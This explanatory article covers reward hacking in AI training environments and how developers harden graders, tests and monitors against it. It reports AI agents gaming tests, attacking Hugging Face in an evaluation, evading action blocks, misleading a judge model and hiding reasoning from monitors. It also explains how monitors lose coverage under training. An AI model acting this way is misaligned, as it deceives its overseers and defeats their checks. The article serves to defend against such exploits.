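In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed driven mainly by wanting to understand how the scorer worked.

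Anthropic reviewed its training environments in April 2026, freezing changes to them for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults such as exploitable rewards, broken tasks and misconfiguration, and returned those to training only after repairs. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

A team can't find every broken task in advance, so it also helps to let the policy report the ones it finds. Zhong and colleagues let models stop and ask for human help when they found an error in a task. This cut cheating from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but it reduced cheating much less in Claude Opus 4.1. Performance on normal tasks fell slightly.

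These models were not trained with that option. In training, a fixed reward for reporting could teach the policy to report hard tasks instead of attempting them, much as Composer sent broken tool calls. The reward should therefore depend on whether a reviewer confirms the fault.

Removing impossible tasks doesn't remove the incentive to cheat on hard ones, where exploits can still outnumber honest solutions.

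### Keeping the grader and the answers out of reach

Restricting what a policy can access prevents some exploits outright. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) let a policy edit its own grader to study what happens inside the model, but acknowledges that removing that permission is generally simpler than intervening in the model's internals.

Thaman tested environments that protected the grader's files, required strict output formats, limited file access, randomized intermediate results and verified each step. Together, these restrictions reduced exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% of cases, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Protecting the grader and its formats had the largest effect on its own, reducing exploits by 41.5%, and limiting file access reduced them by 36.9%.

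Thaman's results are strong evidence that basic access controls help, but they come from existing models that were not trained in the hardened environments. A policy trained there for thousands of steps may find exploits that those models did not. Rogero reports that when Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain actions on the code-hosting site GitHub, its agents tried to get around the block with other commands.

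Making tests read-only is a weaker protection, because a policy can still write code that treats the tested inputs as special cases. Zhong and colleagues found that read-only tests worked well against Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing tests.

### Held-out tests and a second independent check

Hiding the tests prevents the policy from tailoring its code to their contents. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, this reduced successful cheating almost to zero, but it also lowered performance on normal tasks because the models lost useful feedback.

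A team can compromise by showing the policy some tests and keeping others hidden. A widening gap between the two pass rates is then a warning sign. Suppose that before training, 60% of programs pass the visible tests and 57% pass the hidden ones. If training raises these figures to 85% and 62%, the gap has grown from 3 points to 23, and most of the improvement on the visible tests has not carried over to the hidden ones.

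Once hidden tests contribute to the reward, training can gradually teach the policy how to pass them, even if it never reads them. A separate set of tests should therefore stay out of the reward. Even this set can't catch a fault that none of the tests check for, such as mishandling the shop's customers who share an email address.

A second check helps most when its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. If tests accept 10% of bad fixes and a reviewer independently accepts 20%, only 2% get past both. If the reviewer accepts every bad fix that passes the tests, 10% still get through.

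Models used as judges often miss cheating in complex code. Zhong and colleagues asked two Claude models to look for cheating in attempts that had passed impossible tasks. The models detected 86% to 89% of the cheats in single-file exercises but only 42% to 65% in larger projects. In one project, Claude Opus 4.1 defended code that contradicted the instructions as "backward compatibility", and the judge accepted that explanation.

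One possible remedy is to show the judge the code and its results but not the policy's explanation. *CriticHack* did something related when it restored irrelevant objects before showing the scene to the reward model. But without the explanation, the judge may lack information it needs, and the policy can still put persuasive text in the code.

Using a monitor as part of the reward can also make the monitor less reliable. Suppose a policy uses two exploits equally often, and the monitor always catches the first and never the second. The monitor initially detects half of the cheating. If training penalizes what the monitor catches, the policy eventually uses only the second exploit, and the detection rate falls to zero.

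Rogero reports that using a monitor of a model's written reasoning as part of its reward can teach the model to hide its reasoning while it continues to hack the reward. A team should therefore keep at least one monitor out of the reward and use it only for audits. Anthropic uses a classifier to watch for sandbox escapes during training, and says it modified the classifier to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it.

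### Changing what the training prompt permits

Prompting a policy not to use an exploit can backfire during training if the grader still rewards the exploit. Attempts that use it anyway then get more reward than attempts that follow the instruction and fail, so the policy may learn to ignore instructions as well as to cheat.

In *inoculation prompting*, developers write training prompts that allow the exploit or even request it, so a policy that uses it is following instructions. They leave this permission out when they deploy the model. In one experiment, Anthropic trained a model on examples of cheating on tests, with prompts that requested the cheating, and the model did not learn to cheat.

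Rogero calls this one of the more successful remedies for the wider misconduct in the November 2025 study, but adds that researchers don't understand well why it works. One explanation is that when a policy has permission to use an exploit, it learns less from doing so about how to act elsewhere. Similarly, students whose teacher asks them to find flaws in an exam won't necessarily become dishonest in other exams.

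Inoculation prompting leaves the broken test in place, so the policy still earns rewards without learning the intended task. It can also leave the misconduct dormant. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide misconduct until certain features of the context trigger it. After using inoculation prompts, a team should therefore test the model with several kinds of prompt, including ones that resemble the training prompts and ones that mention a grader.

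Prompts should also describe the environment accurately. Anthropic advises evaluators to write "You should not access the internet" instead of telling the model that it has no access. A model that is falsely told it has no access may mistake the real systems it reaches for part of a simulation.

### Retraining after a fix

Repairing an environment stops it from rewarding the exploit but doesn't undo what the policy has learned. When Anthropic found the notes to the reviewer, it discarded three days of training by returning to a checkpoint from before the behavior appeared, then changed the environments and resumed training. This is safer than continuing to train the faulty policy, because the exploit may have spread to tasks where the repaired environments don't correct it.

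Rolling back leaves the policy free to find another exploit. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* reports that models trained to find loopholes in regulations kept finding new ones after earlier ones were closed. Models trained on historical regulations also transferred this skill to two sets of artificial rules, where in the best case they found loopholes at a rate more than 15 points higher than models trained directly on those rules.

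Teams need to search for exploits again after each repair. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* notes that closing one exploit can leave others in the same task, and that developers must check whether a repair also blocks legitimate solutions. It investigates whether a weaker model can find and repair enough faults to protect a grader from stronger models. Such protection would be useful because the policy often becomes more capable during training than the models that helped prepare its environment.

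### A checklist for accepting an environment

Before an environment enters training, the team should be able to answer yes to each of these questions:

1. Does the reference solution pass, and does an empty submission fail?
2. Do several correct solutions pass, including ones that use different methods and names?
3. Do the written instructions contain every requirement that the tests check?
4. Does the grader run on a separate machine, where the policy can't read or change the tests, the solution or the recorded score?
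5. Does the environment block internet access unless the task needs it, and has the team tested the block?
6. Has a strong model tried to cheat inside a closed copy, under supervision, and has the team repeated the search after every repair? Even a careful search can miss an exploit, so accepted attempts still need checking during training.
7. Do honest solutions still pass after the repairs?
8. Do the logs record file access, changes to tests, network requests and attempts that the training program discards?
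9. Has the team kept some tests and at least one monitor out of the reward, and written down what gap between visible and held-out results will pause training?
10. Can the policy report a broken task, and does a person verify the report before it earns any reward?
11. Does a second reviewer have to agree before anyone dismisses a warning?
12. Has the team saved a checkpoint from before the environment enters training, and will it repeat these checks whenever the environment or the policy changes substantially?
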